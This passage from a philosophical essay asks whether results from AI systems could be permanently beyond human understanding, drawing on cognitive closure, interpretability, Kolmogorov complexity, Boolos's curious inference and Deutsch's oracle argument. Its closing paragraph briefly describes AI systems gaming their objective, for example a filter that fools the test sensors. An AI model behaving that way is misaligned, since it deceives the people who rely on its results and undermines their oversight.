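Boudry, Vlerick and Edis go further and give positive reasons to doubt that closure ever happens. They object that pessimists usually consider only a single, unaided brain. Nobody can see ultraviolet light unaided, but instruments turn it into something we can see, so it would be odd to call people closed to it. Writing extends memory, and mathematics lets scientists model a climate that no one could hold in their head. People also extend one another's understanding. Probably no single scientist understands everything that went into discovering the Higgs boson, but the physicists involved understand it between them.

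Metaphor is the extension that bears most directly on new concepts. Newton explained how a planet could stay in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain. Ernest Rutherford later explained the atom by comparing it to planets in orbit. People had first understood orbits through a metaphor, and orbits were now familiar enough to explain something else. Rutherford's picture was wrong in important ways, but physics students still learn it and use its failures to approach quantum theory. Physicists also have several mathematical versions of quantum mechanics that make the same predictions but suggest different comparisons. One treats a quantum state as something like a wave, and another treats it as something like a spread of probabilities, some of which can be negative. With practice, experts come to sense what sort of answer to expect before they calculate it, which is what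 de Regt requires for a theory to be intelligible.

Boudry and his colleagues illustrate how badly a prediction of closure can fail by imagining extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors note that humans have always lived among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time unless their biology changes. Human biology has hardly changed since then, yet people do understand curved space-time. This is a strong reply to Pinker's argument, because our ancestors had no more use for general relativity than for a theory of consciousness. If people could not understand theories that their ancestors had no evolutionary need for, they could not understand most of modern physics.

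The same paper compares an animal's mind to an adding machine and the human mind to a universal computer. The two machines share an ancestry, but the adding machine has rigid limits, while the universal computer can take on new tasks indefinitely. The paper predicts that if science does run into limits, it will be like walking into a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last, rather than into a wall. It places the burden of proof on the pessimists, who would have to show for each alleged mystery that no possible combination of aids, including those not yet invented, would bring people any closer to a solution.

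Nobody could meet that burden at present, and failing to meet it doesn't show that the pessimists are wrong. *The end of inquiry?* (Boudry and Vlerick, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that there is "no good reason to suspect" an outer limit to human comprehension. This is defensible as a statement about the evidence, but a process can be open-ended without being able to reach everything. Someone who starts at 0 and keeps adding 2 will never run out of new numbers, but will never reach 7. Metaphors likewise start from something people already understand and carry over part of its structure. If a concept had no useful likeness to anything people could reach this way, a longer chain of metaphors would not help.

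The historical record is also a biased sample, since it contains only ideas that once seemed incomprehensible and that people later understood, such as the motion of the Earth. Any idea closed to human minds would be missing from the record because nobody would have formed it. The record does show that an idea's initial strangeness is poor evidence that humans can't understand it, but we can't use it to estimate how many ideas are closed to us.

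Boudry and his colleagues concede that they cannot rule out theories that no one will ever fully comprehend. The swamp they describe is also less comforting than it sounds. If each step in understanding a result took twice the effort of the last, people might give up after a century with most of it still obscure. The result would not be permanently incomprehensible, strictly speaking, since more time and better tools would have helped, but that would make no practical difference to the people who gave up.

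### Alien concepts in AI systems

For most of its history, this debate had no examples, because people could compare themselves only with animals, which understand less science than we do, and with imaginary beings. Researchers can now study neural networks, which may classify things in ways that people do not and whose internal workings can be inspected.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines C_M as the set of concepts that a machine can understand and C_H as the set that a human can. With effort or a good explanation, people may come to understand some of the concepts that are in C_M but not in C_H. The rest are *alien concepts*, which affect what the machine does but which people cannot translate into human terms at all. They are a form of cognitive closure that researchers can locate and measure.

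Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, use the word "alien" in a weaker sense. They describe some machine concepts in chess as "alien, but learnable", since strong players did learn them. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, and they want researchers to coin new words for the concepts they find. They accept that any machine concept might have a description in ordinary words, though it could be long and clumsy, so their concern is convenience and communication, and they don't claim that any concept is closed to human minds. They also borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can learn what lies just beyond their present ability if someone helps them. This suggests that a concept far out of reach today might still be learnable through a series of small steps, and would be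 closed only if no such series existed.

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network by its internal mechanisms, depends on there being few alien concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of a certain class. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have time, good explanations and aids to memory and thought. The principle resembles Deutsch's claim about universal explainers, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge as an influence.

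They argue that the field needs it, because researchers could hardly explain networks to people if most of what mattered in the networks were incomprehensible, but they don't argue that it is true. Others in the field seem to work on the same basis. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as a working assumption of many researchers that a network's algorithms "admit some level of human-understandable description". *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) describes the weak principle as a conjecture that researchers usually leave implicit, and its formal results deliberately do not depend on it.

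This is a sensible bet, because people who act on the principle may learn a great deal if it is true and will lose some years of work if it is false. But that is not evidence for the principle. Even a proof of the weak principle would leave the larger question open. Researchers could understand most of what a network does but have a few of its concepts they could never grasp, and one useful result that depended on those concepts would show that a result can be valuable and permanently incomprehensible. Only the strong principle would rule this out. It applies to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. Until somebody does, a defender could answer any counterexample by saying that the intelligence in it belongs to a different class.

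Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to try to show that alien concepts could exist. They define a property of a network's internal states as any way of dividing those states into two groups. If there are infinitely many possible states, there are uncountably many properties, but any language has only countably many finite descriptions, so some properties have no description. Real networks have a finite number of states, N, and therefore 2^N properties. Each property could in principle be described by listing the states in one group, but most of the lists would be hopelessly long.

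The mathematics is correct but shows little about human minds, because the shortage of descriptions would affect a machine's language as much as ours. As Pierucci and colleagues point out, nearly all of the properties are also arbitrary divisions that no network uses. Any distinction that a trained network does draw has a finite description, which is the network itself. Counting can't settle whether people could find a description that they understood.

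Interpretability researchers often choose a human concept, such as truthfulness or refusal, and look for something inside a neural network that corresponds to it. This method will mainly find human concepts, whatever else the network contains. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers usually credit it for finding structures that people can then name. The concepts found so far therefore look familiar, but this is weak evidence that networks contain few alien ones.

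The paper's examples are hypothetical, so they are not evidence that neural networks contain many concepts humans lack. In one, a single internal feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Violated expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the network might be tracking something more exact. If researchers found such a feature, they would start with a rough translation and a set of cases to refine it on, which is how people have often acquired new concepts.

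### Recognising a closed concept

If some concept is closed to humans, it is not clear that anyone could find this out. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis argue that McGinn runs into a paradox. To be sure that consciousness is a permanent mystery, he would have to know what consciousness is like, how the human mind works, and why the two don't fit. By his own theory, he can't know that much about consciousness. They mention that Uriah Kriegel avoids the paradox by holding that we also don't know why the mystery seems mysterious. That is more consistent, but it leaves no way to tell a closed question from a hard one. Daniel Dennett thinks that even stating a supposedly unanswerable question is risky, because "you set in motion the very process that might well prove you wrong".

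People can sometimes prove that something is impossible for them, as when mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that nobody can trisect every angle with a ruler and compass. They could prove this because the rules specify exactly what the two instruments can do. Nobody has a comparable specification of what human minds can do, let alone human minds with tools that don't exist yet. If neuroscience or the study of learning ever produced one, it might become possible to prove that a concept is closed to human minds, and people might follow the proof without grasping the concept.

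An AI system might also be able to judge that a concept is beyond us, as we judge that some concepts are beyond dogs. It could have the concept, study how people learn, and report that no human will ever understand it. People could test its judgement by asking it to predict what various students would learn from various courses. If its predictions were reliably right, people would have good reason to believe its report as far as existing teaching methods are concerned. Those predictions would be weaker evidence that methods nobody has tried would also fail.

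The best realistic evidence that a concept is closed to human minds would probably be that AI systems passed it to one another easily, while good teachers and able students worked at it for generations and still could not explain, extend or repair anything that depended on it. If the same students could master other subjects just as long and intricate, it would be a reasonable guess that the concept was closed to them.

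People might often not notice that a concept is closed to them. Vlerick and Boudry's cases include people who cannot reach the true theory but are comfortable with a false one, so they don't feel baffled. An AI system might leave its audience with the same false comfort if it explained an alien concept in terms of the nearest human one.

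## Results too large for a human mind

A result may use only concepts people already have and still be too big for anyone to take in. A proof could run to a trillion lines, each a routine step that any student can follow. Deutsch's answer to this half of his dilemma is that machines can make up for whatever speed and memory the brain lacks. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that all hardware limits on human thought come down to speed and memory, and that people can raise both to the level of any other entity in the universe. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to think just as fast. He conceded that some problems, such as large cases of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities), would still take longer than the age of the universe, but those would defeat an AI system too.

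### Carrying out every step

Deutsch's answer doesn't separate enlarging the brain from giving it a computer to work with. If people enlarge the brain, it becomes unclear whether a *human* has understood the result, as with the therapy in Chiang's story. A computer lets people do more without changing the brain, but whether they understand more depends on what the brain gets back from the computer.

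Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. Einstein used the pencil to store intermediate results and catch slips, but the results that mattered ended up in his head, where he could reason further with them. The clerk who carries out an AI system's program by hand never has the results in mind in this way. Similarly, a five-year-old could learn the few logical operations that a computer chip performs and carry them out with cards for as long as she liked. If she lost a card, she couldn't work out what had been on it, and she might not notice that the loss mattered.

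One response is that the clerk and the paper together understand, even though the clerk alone doesn't. Philosophers have argued about this since John Searle described a man who answers questions in Chinese by looking up rules, without knowing any Chinese. Even if the response is right, someone who owns a machine that understands a result is no better off than the memoriser who has an AI system to repair her recipe, and is helpless if the machine breaks.

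A better reply is that people don't need to carry out every step to understand a result. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, someone can pair the first with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on. Each of the 500,000 pairs adds up to 1,000,001, so the total is 500,000,500,000. A person who sees this understands the sum better than someone who spent a month adding, and can use the same method for the numbers up to 2,000,000. Programmers shorten things in a similar way. A few million machine instructions mean nothing to a reader, but someone who works out that one stretch sorts a list and another checks a password can think about sorting and passwords instead.

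People can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, so they almost always understand large subjects by replacing many small items with one new concept. This works only if a shorter version exists. Suppose an idea took 100,000 pages to write down, nobody could follow any page without keeping most of the others in mind, and no summary preserved what was useful about it. Nobody could understand that idea, even though it could be stored on paper. The question is whether any useful result is like this.

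### Strings with no short description

It is easy to prove that some things have no shorter version. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a very short program, roughly "print 0 a million times". Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

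There are 2^n strings of n bits. A description that is more than k bits shorter has at most n − k − 1 bits, and the number of strings that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1.

Each of these shorter descriptions can describe at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^k of the original strings has a description more than k bits shorter. With k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million. Compression programs work on ordinary files because those files are full of repetition, which makes them very unusual strings.

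A cleverer language would make little difference. It could give one chosen string a one-letter name, but other strings would then need longer names. Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives the standard proof that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed number of bits. That number is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

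Nearly all of these strings are useless, because a million random bits are not a proof or a design of anything. The strings therefore don't show that most results are beyond understanding.

Encryption keys are an exception, because they are random but useful. A bank can use a 256-bit key to decrypt a message, and can check the key by seeing whether the result is readable. But nothing about the key is beyond human understanding. It decrypts the message because the sender encrypted the message with it, and the cipher's designers can explain how that works. The individual bits are random, so their values have no explanation.

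Description length is also a poor guide to how hard something is to understand. An old telephone directory has a very long shortest description but is easy to understand. A proof can have a short description and still be hard to understand. However long a theorem's shortest proof is, one sentence can describe it as the first proof of that theorem found by searching through all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. A computer with enough time could expand that sentence into a trillion lines, so by Kolmogorov's measure the proof contains hardly any more information than the theorem. But the sentence doesn't help anyone understand the proof. For proofs, the length that matters is that of the shortest one written out in full, which depends a great deal on which concepts it may use.

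### How a new concept can shorten a proof

Kurt Gödel noticed in 1936 how large this effect can be. In first-order arithmetic one can make claims about all numbers. In second-order arithmetic one can also make claims about all *sets* of numbers, in third-order arithmetic about sets of those sets, and so on upwards. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, states Gödel's speed-up theorem as follows. Choose any computable function g, growing as fast as you like. At each level there are infinitely many theorems for which

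k > g(l),

where k is the length of the shortest proof at that level and l is the length of the shortest proof one level up. If g(l) is 2 to the power l, for instance, then there are infinitely many theorems whose lower-level proofs are more than exponentially longer. Gödel's claim went without a public proof for a long time. An abstract on PhilArchive describes a 1994 paper by Samuel Buss as giving the first publicly known one, with length measured in steps. The level of the theory isn't the only thing that matters, either. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008) points out that the length of a proof also depends on how one presents the theory.

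In 1987 the logician George Boolos found a concrete example, which he called a "curious inference". In ordinary notation it has five premises:

1. f(n, 1) = 2
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
4. 1 is D.
5. If x is D, then x + 1 is D.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) is D, whatever D means. Most people see that this follows, because premises 4 and 5 together imply that every whole number from 1 up is D, and f(5, 5) is one of those numbers.

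A first-order proof cannot use that thought, because the premises include no principle of induction and first-order logic cannot express "everything one can reach from 1 by adding 1". Roughly, the proof has to reduce f(5, 5) to 1 + 1 + 1 + … and then apply premise 5 once for each step. This takes a huge number of steps because f grows so fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2 to the power x, and f(3, x) is a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. A stack of four twos is 65,536. A stack of five is a number with 19,729 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is vastly larger.

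Ketland (2025), in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, reports Boolos's result that every proof of his inference in a standard first-order system contains at least f(4, 4) symbols. Boolos called writing one down "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility" for any creature or device. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, give a still larger figure, on the order of f(5, 5) steps, for "cut-free" systems, in which a proof cannot establish a general lemma and then apply it. Most automatic theorem provers rely on such systems.

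In second-order logic, the proof fits on a page. Call a set *inductive* if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The main step is to show that f(x, y) is in N for all x and y in N. By premise 1 the first value of f(1, y) is 2, which is in N, and by premise 2 each later value is 2 more than the one before, so all of them are in N. Now suppose that f(x, y) is in N for every y in N. Then f(x + 1, 1) is 2, which is in N, and by premise 3 each later value of f(x + 1, y) comes from applying f(x, …) to the one before, so all of them are in N too. The claim therefore holds for every x in N, and in particular f(5, 5) is in N.

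Finally, premises 4 and 5 imply that the set of things that are D is inductive. Everything in N belongs to every inductive set, so everything in N is D, including f(5, 5), which nobody has had to calculate.

The proof's entire reduction in length comes from defining N. That definition requires a principle that first-order logic lacks, which is that for any condition one can state, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Ketland breaks the argument into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL verifies each one quickly. Automatic provers generally don't find the definition on their own, but Benzmüller and colleagues report that once a person supplies the notion of an inductive set, the provers supply the remaining lemmas and finish in milliseconds.

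Ketland gives a less exotic example. He imagines a room of 100 people, each of whom lives in exactly one house in a street of 99 houses. At least two of them must share a house, and people who know no mathematics told him that such inferences were obvious. But he estimates that a first-order proof that mentions only people and houses, and no numbers or sets, would probably take more than 100 million symbols. Merely stating in this style that a library has at least a million books would take about ten kilometres of print.

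### What speed-up shows about permanent limits

Boolos's example shows that the length of a proof doesn't establish that a theorem is beyond human understanding, because the same theorem can have another proof that is shorter by an unimaginable factor. In *A Lost Proof*, Benzmüller and Kerber attribute the length to keeping the proof at the level of logic used to state the problem. A trillion-line proof from an AI system might be long for the same reason. It might shrink to a few pages once somebody finds the right definition, and nobody could rule that out by examining the trillion lines.

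Gödel's theorem gives some support to the other side, though, because the speed-up never stops. Also, in any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, no computable function of a theorem's length gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a computer could find out whether any statement was provable by checking every proof up to the limit, but Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can do that. So whatever fixed set of axioms and definitions people use, some short theorems will have only enormously long proofs.

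People are not known to be limited to any fixed set of axioms or logics. They invented second-order logic and set theory, and they can keep adding axioms. But a new axiom is useful only as far as people have reasons to accept it. Adding the theorem itself as an axiom always gives a one-line proof, but that proof explains nothing. Similarly, an AI system might offer a one-page proof that rests on an axiom no human could see to be true, and people would understand the result no better despite the shorter proof.

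No machine could write down Boolos's first-order proof either, so it can't be an example of what AI systems might produce. The relevant proofs are those too long for a person to read but short enough for a machine to store. Someone who read a page of 3,000 characters every minute, for 2,000 hours a year over 50 years, would read 18 billion characters. A proof of a trillion characters fits on an ordinary disk and would take about 56 such careers to read. Fifty-six people could divide it among themselves, as mathematicians already have to do with some very large proofs, but combining what they each read might never give them an explanation of why the theorem is true.

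### Attempts to prove that AI will be incomprehensible

Some writers think mathematics already settles the question. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that some decisions made by advanced AI systems will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that, for certain decisions, no human will be able to completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

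His main example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. The bank could tell a refused applicant, "You would have got the loan if your income had been 5,000 higher." That may be exactly true, and the bank can check it by running the network again. It doesn't describe everything the network does, but an applicant rarely needs that. A list of all hundred facts and all the network's weights would be accurate but useless, while an explanation that gave only the two most important facts would be readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

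Yampolskiy supports the general claim with the counting argument. Any decision, together with the model and data behind it, can be encoded as a whole number, and it is a theorem that no compression method shortens every whole number. He infers that some decisions of advanced AI systems will have no accurate explanation shorter than the full model, but to establish this he would need to show that the numbers encoding those decisions don't compress. A system that predicts well has presumably found regularities, so its decisions are not random numbers, though they could still be too complicated for anyone to follow. He also quotes researchers who warn that Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information something contains, not how hard it is to understand.

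He also argues that a human could never fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. But a person can understand a thing without having a separate mental state for each of its states. A child can understand how a mechanical counter with a hundred wheels works, even though it has 10^100 possible readings.

Yampolskiy's use of Gödel's incompleteness theorem is even weaker. According to the theorem, any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. Yampolskiy maps an AI system's decisions onto statements about numbers, and explanations onto proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He admits that the mapping need not preserve what the decisions are about, but then one could just as well map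 every decision onto a statement that is easy to prove. The theorem also gives no reason to think that machines will understand what people can't, because an AI system that uses the same axioms can't prove those statements either.

Yampolskiy's remaining prediction, that people will in practice fail to follow some explanations from far more capable systems, is plausible. He compares people to a simple machine facing a task that only a more powerful kind of machine can perform. But he then grants that people belong to the same class of machine as those systems, "even if theoretically, given infinite time", which gives up the claim that no amount of time could help. His final conclusion, that no explanation can be both accurate and understandable unless it is trivial, is much too strong. His own paper mentions a counterexample, a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that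 it forces checkmate in twelve moves.

Rao offers something more precise. He treats an AI system as a function f and an explanation as another, simpler function g that people can use to predict f's outputs. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity, his *complexity gap theorem* is that if

K(g) < K(f) − c,

for some fixed constant c, then g and f give different outputs for at least one input. The proof takes a few lines. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f, so f could not have a higher complexity than g.

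This is correct and follows almost directly from the definition of complexity. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that behaves like the AI system, and that program may be far smaller than the system itself. A network with a billion weights that had learned only to add two numbers could be explained in one line without any error. The theorem also doesn't limit how small the disagreement can be, so an explanation could be wrong about only one input in a trillion. Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret and negligible error all at once, and that some proposed rules implicitly require the impossible. The complexity gap theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it also depends on how complex the useful systems are and how complex an explanation people can handle.

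Rao also considers how many cases an explanation must cover. If the explanation is a table that divides each input into ten intervals, three inputs need a thousand entries and a hundred inputs need 10^100. These figures are upper limits, since a function that averages a hundred inputs needs no table. Rao notes that if data with 1,000 dimensions lies close to a surface with only ten, the complexity grows with the surface's ten dimensions.

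Another of his theorems concerns random functions, which give an unpredictable yes or no for each of 2^n inputs. Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of outputs will almost certainly be wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation could copy the right outputs for 60 per cent of the inputs, guess the rest, and be wrong about only a fifth of all the inputs. His method of proof works for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the length of the list. But a random function is like the encryption key, because there is no reason for its outputs that anyone could discover.

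These theorems are all about imitation. An explanation in Rao's sense is a smaller device that gives the same outputs. Someone could have one without understanding anything, like the woman who memorised the planetary recipe, because the kind of understanding the astronomer has is not a shorter recipe.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, cites Rao's theorem and goes further. Cheng argues that a full explanation of a large language model would be a complete set of human-readable rules. That would amount to an expert system, the kind of program engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. Expert systems proved much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no set of rules can capture what makes the models valuable. But the history shows only that interviews didn't produce good enough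 rules. Yampolskiy observes that one can in principle convert any neural network into a huge decision tree made only of "if" statements. That tree is a set of readable rules and exactly as capable as the network. It is too large for anyone to understand as it stands, but Cheng's argument gives no reason to think that every version of it must be so large.

### What a real counterexample would need

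To show that size alone can put a result permanently beyond human understanding, someone would need a usable result with enough structure that there was something to understand. It would also need to have no explanation short enough for people to learn, even if they shared the work. The last two requirements are hard to meet together, because structure usually makes a shorter explanation possible.

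A result could have millions of separate regularities and no general principle behind them. Cell biology is a little like this, and biologists cope by specialising, which works because they can understand a good deal about one part of a cell while ignoring most of the others. Specialising would help less with a machine-made design of ten thousand parts in which the job of each part depended on what nearly all the others were doing. Engineers might learn how the design responds to small changes around each of its normal operating conditions, but they might never be able to say why it works as a whole or how to redesign it for a new purpose.

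If the AI system that made the design could readily adapt and repair it, that would suggest the design has structure. It would also mean that some sort of explanation exists that is no larger than the system's weights and working notes, because these must contain whatever the system uses to adapt the design. Such an explanation could still contain trillions of numbers.

Nobody has yet produced a result that clearly meets all these conditions. Enormous computer proofs and chess tablebases (tables that list the outcome of every position with only a few pieces) are large enough, but they may still have shorter explanations.

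It would be hard to show that a large result has no shorter description that a human could understand. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that, for any fixed and reliable system of axioms, there is a length beyond which the system cannot prove that any particular string has no shorter description, even though nearly all strings have none. If it could, a short program could search the system's proofs for the first one showing that some string takes more than a billion bits to describe, and then print that string. The program would itself be a description of the string in far fewer than a billion bits, contradicting the proof.

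Proofs are easier in one respect, since Boolos showed that every first-order proof of his conclusion is impossibly long. But he could show this only because he had fixed the rules in advance, and his own second-order proof avoided the limit by using different rules. As with closed concepts, the best available evidence that a result has no short, readable version would be repeated failure to find one under favourable conditions. If AI systems regularly found such versions of other enormous results but kept failing with this one, it would become reasonable to suspect that it had none.

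## Whether a result without an explanation is useful

A result may have an explanation that nobody can follow, because the result depends on closed concepts or is too large for anyone to learn. Such an explanation doesn't help the people who use the result, so Deutsch's argument about the limits of unexplained predictions applies here too, even though he doesn't believe any such results exist.

### What the oracle leaves people to do

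In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch argues against *instrumentalism*, the view that a scientific theory is only a tool for making predictions. He imagines that a visiting alien scientist has given us an oracle that predicts the result of every experiment but explains nothing. If instrumentalists were right, he says, then with the oracle we would have no further use for scientific theories except as entertainment.

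Deutsch then asks how people would use the oracle to build a spaceship. They would have to give it a design and describe a test flight, and it would predict how the ship would perform. If it predicted an explosion on take-off, they would have to work out the cause and the fix themselves. He thinks they couldn't begin to improve the design without understanding how the ship was meant to work. The same is true of designing a better mousetrap. In research, people would need a theory and an idea for a test before they had anything to ask the oracle.

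So the oracle would replace experiments but not theories, saving the cost of laboratories and the lives of test pilots. It wouldn't replace every experiment, because users would have to describe each one in enough detail, and sometimes it would be easier just to do it. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives us the result of any experiment we carry out but no explanations.

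This comparison is the most convincing part of the argument. People have always had the physical world to experiment on, but they learned little from it when they had no good ideas about what to try. Deutsch mentions the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. Nobody tests it, because it doesn't explain how the cure would work and there are infinitely many theories like it. A fast oracle would let people test more of these theories, but not all of them.

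However, Deutsch overstates how much people need to understand before they can improve a design. Suppose the ship has thirty parts, each with ten possible versions. Asking the oracle about all 10^30 possible ships would take about 30 trillion years at a billion questions a second. But only 270 of them differ from the exploding ship in one part, and only 35,235 differ in exactly two. If one of those would fly, an assistant who knew nothing about rockets could find it by asking about each in turn. People can sometimes repair a design this way if it nearly works already, but they need some idea of what is wrong if the repair requires many coordinated changes.

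Someone might also try to extract explanations from the oracle by asking it to predict the result of an experiment in which a hundred good engineers study the ship for ten years and then write a report. A perfect oracle could predict the report, but Deutsch's point about describing experiments rules this out in practice, because nobody could describe a hundred engineers in enough detail. That obstacle comes from the oracle's interface, however, and an AI system trained on what engineers write has a much more convenient one.

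### Forecasts and tests

Deutsch concedes that in a few applications, such as weather forecasting, people might be almost as satisfied with pure predictions as with an explanatory theory. But he thinks this would strictly be true only if the forecasts were complete and perfect. Real forecasts are neither, so forecasters also explain how they reached them. For example, Deutsch would take more precautions against wind forecast for tomorrow if the cause were a distant hurricane than if it were a nearby area of high pressure. Meteorologists also need explanations to guess which approximations are safe and which further observations would help.

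An instrumentalist could reply that Deutsch actually wants another prediction, about how strong the wind might become if the hurricane changed course. That seems right, but someone who had never heard of hurricanes wouldn't know to ask for it.

In a footnote to *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory* (2016), Deutsch later made the stronger claim that "strictly explanationless predictions cannot exist". He argues that a testable theory must at least explain why a particular experiment would test it, because it must explain which variables could confound the result.

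Suppose an AI system designs a water filter for a town, and nobody knows how the filter's membrane works. Engineers who test it have to assume that the acidity of the water may matter and that the colour of the casing doesn't. They are relying on a limited explanation, mostly about water rather than the membrane. If they aren't sure what matters, they can toss a coin to decide which houses get the filter. Then they mainly need to understand why a coin toss is unlikely to favour one group of houses.

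The footnote is probably right, but it weakens claim B of the opposing argument, that a result with no explanation is of little use. If every testable prediction comes with a little explanation, then no result that people can test is wholly unexplained, and that small amount of explanation may be all a result's users need.

### Instrumentalism at its strongest

The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Deutsch quotes, wrote that the important thing is to predict the images on astronomers' photographic plates. He added that it "simply doesn't matter" whether we attribute them to gravitational fields or to curved space and time. Deutsch says that instrumentalists regard explanations as mere psychological props.

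A more careful instrumentalist could admit that explanations are very useful, but only because they lead people to predictions and designs they would otherwise have missed. An explanation of why the spaceship explodes might direct the engineers to a valve and save them from asking about trillions of other ships. On this view, people need explanations because they can't search very far on their own, and they wouldn't need this one if a machine could find the faulty valve some other way.

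The history of science gives this view some support, because predictions often outlast the explanations that came with them. Engineers still use Newton's formulas to plan space flights, although physicists have given up his idea of gravity as a force acting across empty space. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions from a false picture of the heavens. *Deutsch and Yudkowsky on scientific explanation* (2021) notes that, on the standard view, a theory's merit depends mainly on its predictive accuracy and simplicity, which leaves explanation out.

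Deutsch's best reply is also historical. Newton's theory gave a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed to fix this with a tiny change to the formula for gravity. Einstein fixed it by rethinking what gravity is, and his theory also predicted things nobody had looked for. This is good evidence that explanations help people find new theories, but it doesn't show that a machine has to find them in the same way, or that its users have to understand whatever explanation it has.

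### Schwartz's case for letting machines understand

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022) believes that machines can really understand things, so he is not defending instrumentalism. But he thinks they don't need to explain to us what they understand, and that people should stop expecting to share that understanding.

Schwartz's main example is the top quark, an unstable particle that physicists identify from its decay products. The traditional method looks for features physicists already understand, such as signs of another particle called the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated data does significantly better. Researchers can extract a few familiar quantities from the network, but Schwartz reports that the network always does better than those quantities alone. He thinks the network's power lies in this margin,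 which he expects to grow.

Schwartz also suggests that physicists value symmetry partly because it makes physics simpler for human minds. Machines might use more powerful concepts that no human could ever understand. Mario Krenn and his colleagues argue in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* that a machine that understands something should be able to pass it on to a person. Schwartz replies that we don't expect anyone to teach calculus to a cat.

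The top-quark example is better evidence that unexplained results are useful than that they will stay unexplained. Physicists can check the network because they know which simulated events contained top quarks. They also know exactly what question it answers and understand the theory behind the simulation. They can't follow how the network weighs the evidence, but that is much less than being unable to read a whole theory. Schwartz expects the gap in understanding to become permanent largely because he compares the number of parameters in language models with the number of synapses in animal brains. He estimated that the number of parameters was growing about tenfold a year, but neither number measures what a mind could learn with good teaching.

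### A device that also designs and repairs

Heidari and Mohseni's oracle is more helpful than Deutsch's because it supplies a vaccine on request, while Deutsch's only predicts whether somebody else's vaccine would work. One can imagine a more capable device that designs a spaceship when asked, corrects the design if a flight goes wrong, and suggests what to ask for next, but never explains anything in terms people can follow.

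Most of Deutsch's argument fails against this device, because people no longer have to produce the design, find the fault or think of the next experiment. He argued that they couldn't get a working spaceship without a theory, and with this device they can. The device may well contain explanations, but its users would benefit from them without having them. If Deutsch replied that users could always learn these explanations, he would be defending claim A, that humans can understand whatever has an explanation.

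Even so, some of the work remains with people, including choosing goals. Chua (2026), in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, describes a disagreement about this at a physics conference in Denver. Schwartz suggested that humans may be unable to understand a theory of everything, as cats will never understand chess. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that asking questions is the essence of being a good physicist and is so far entirely a human skill. Yet both predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade.

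If they are right, a machine may become the better judge of which question will lead to the most discoveries, but that doesn't settle which discoveries are worth having. Heidari and Mohseni compare this choice to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. People can make such choices without understanding how a result works. The town, for example, can choose between cleaner and cheaper water without knowing anything about membranes.

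People also have to notice when a result does something they didn't intend. If the town asks for a filter that passes its water tests, a filter that fools the sensors would meet the request. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes AI systems that found surprising experimental designs and control methods, but warns that gaming the objective may be more efficient for a system than doing the research honestly. It concludes that human experts are still vital for telling a breakthrough from an exploit.

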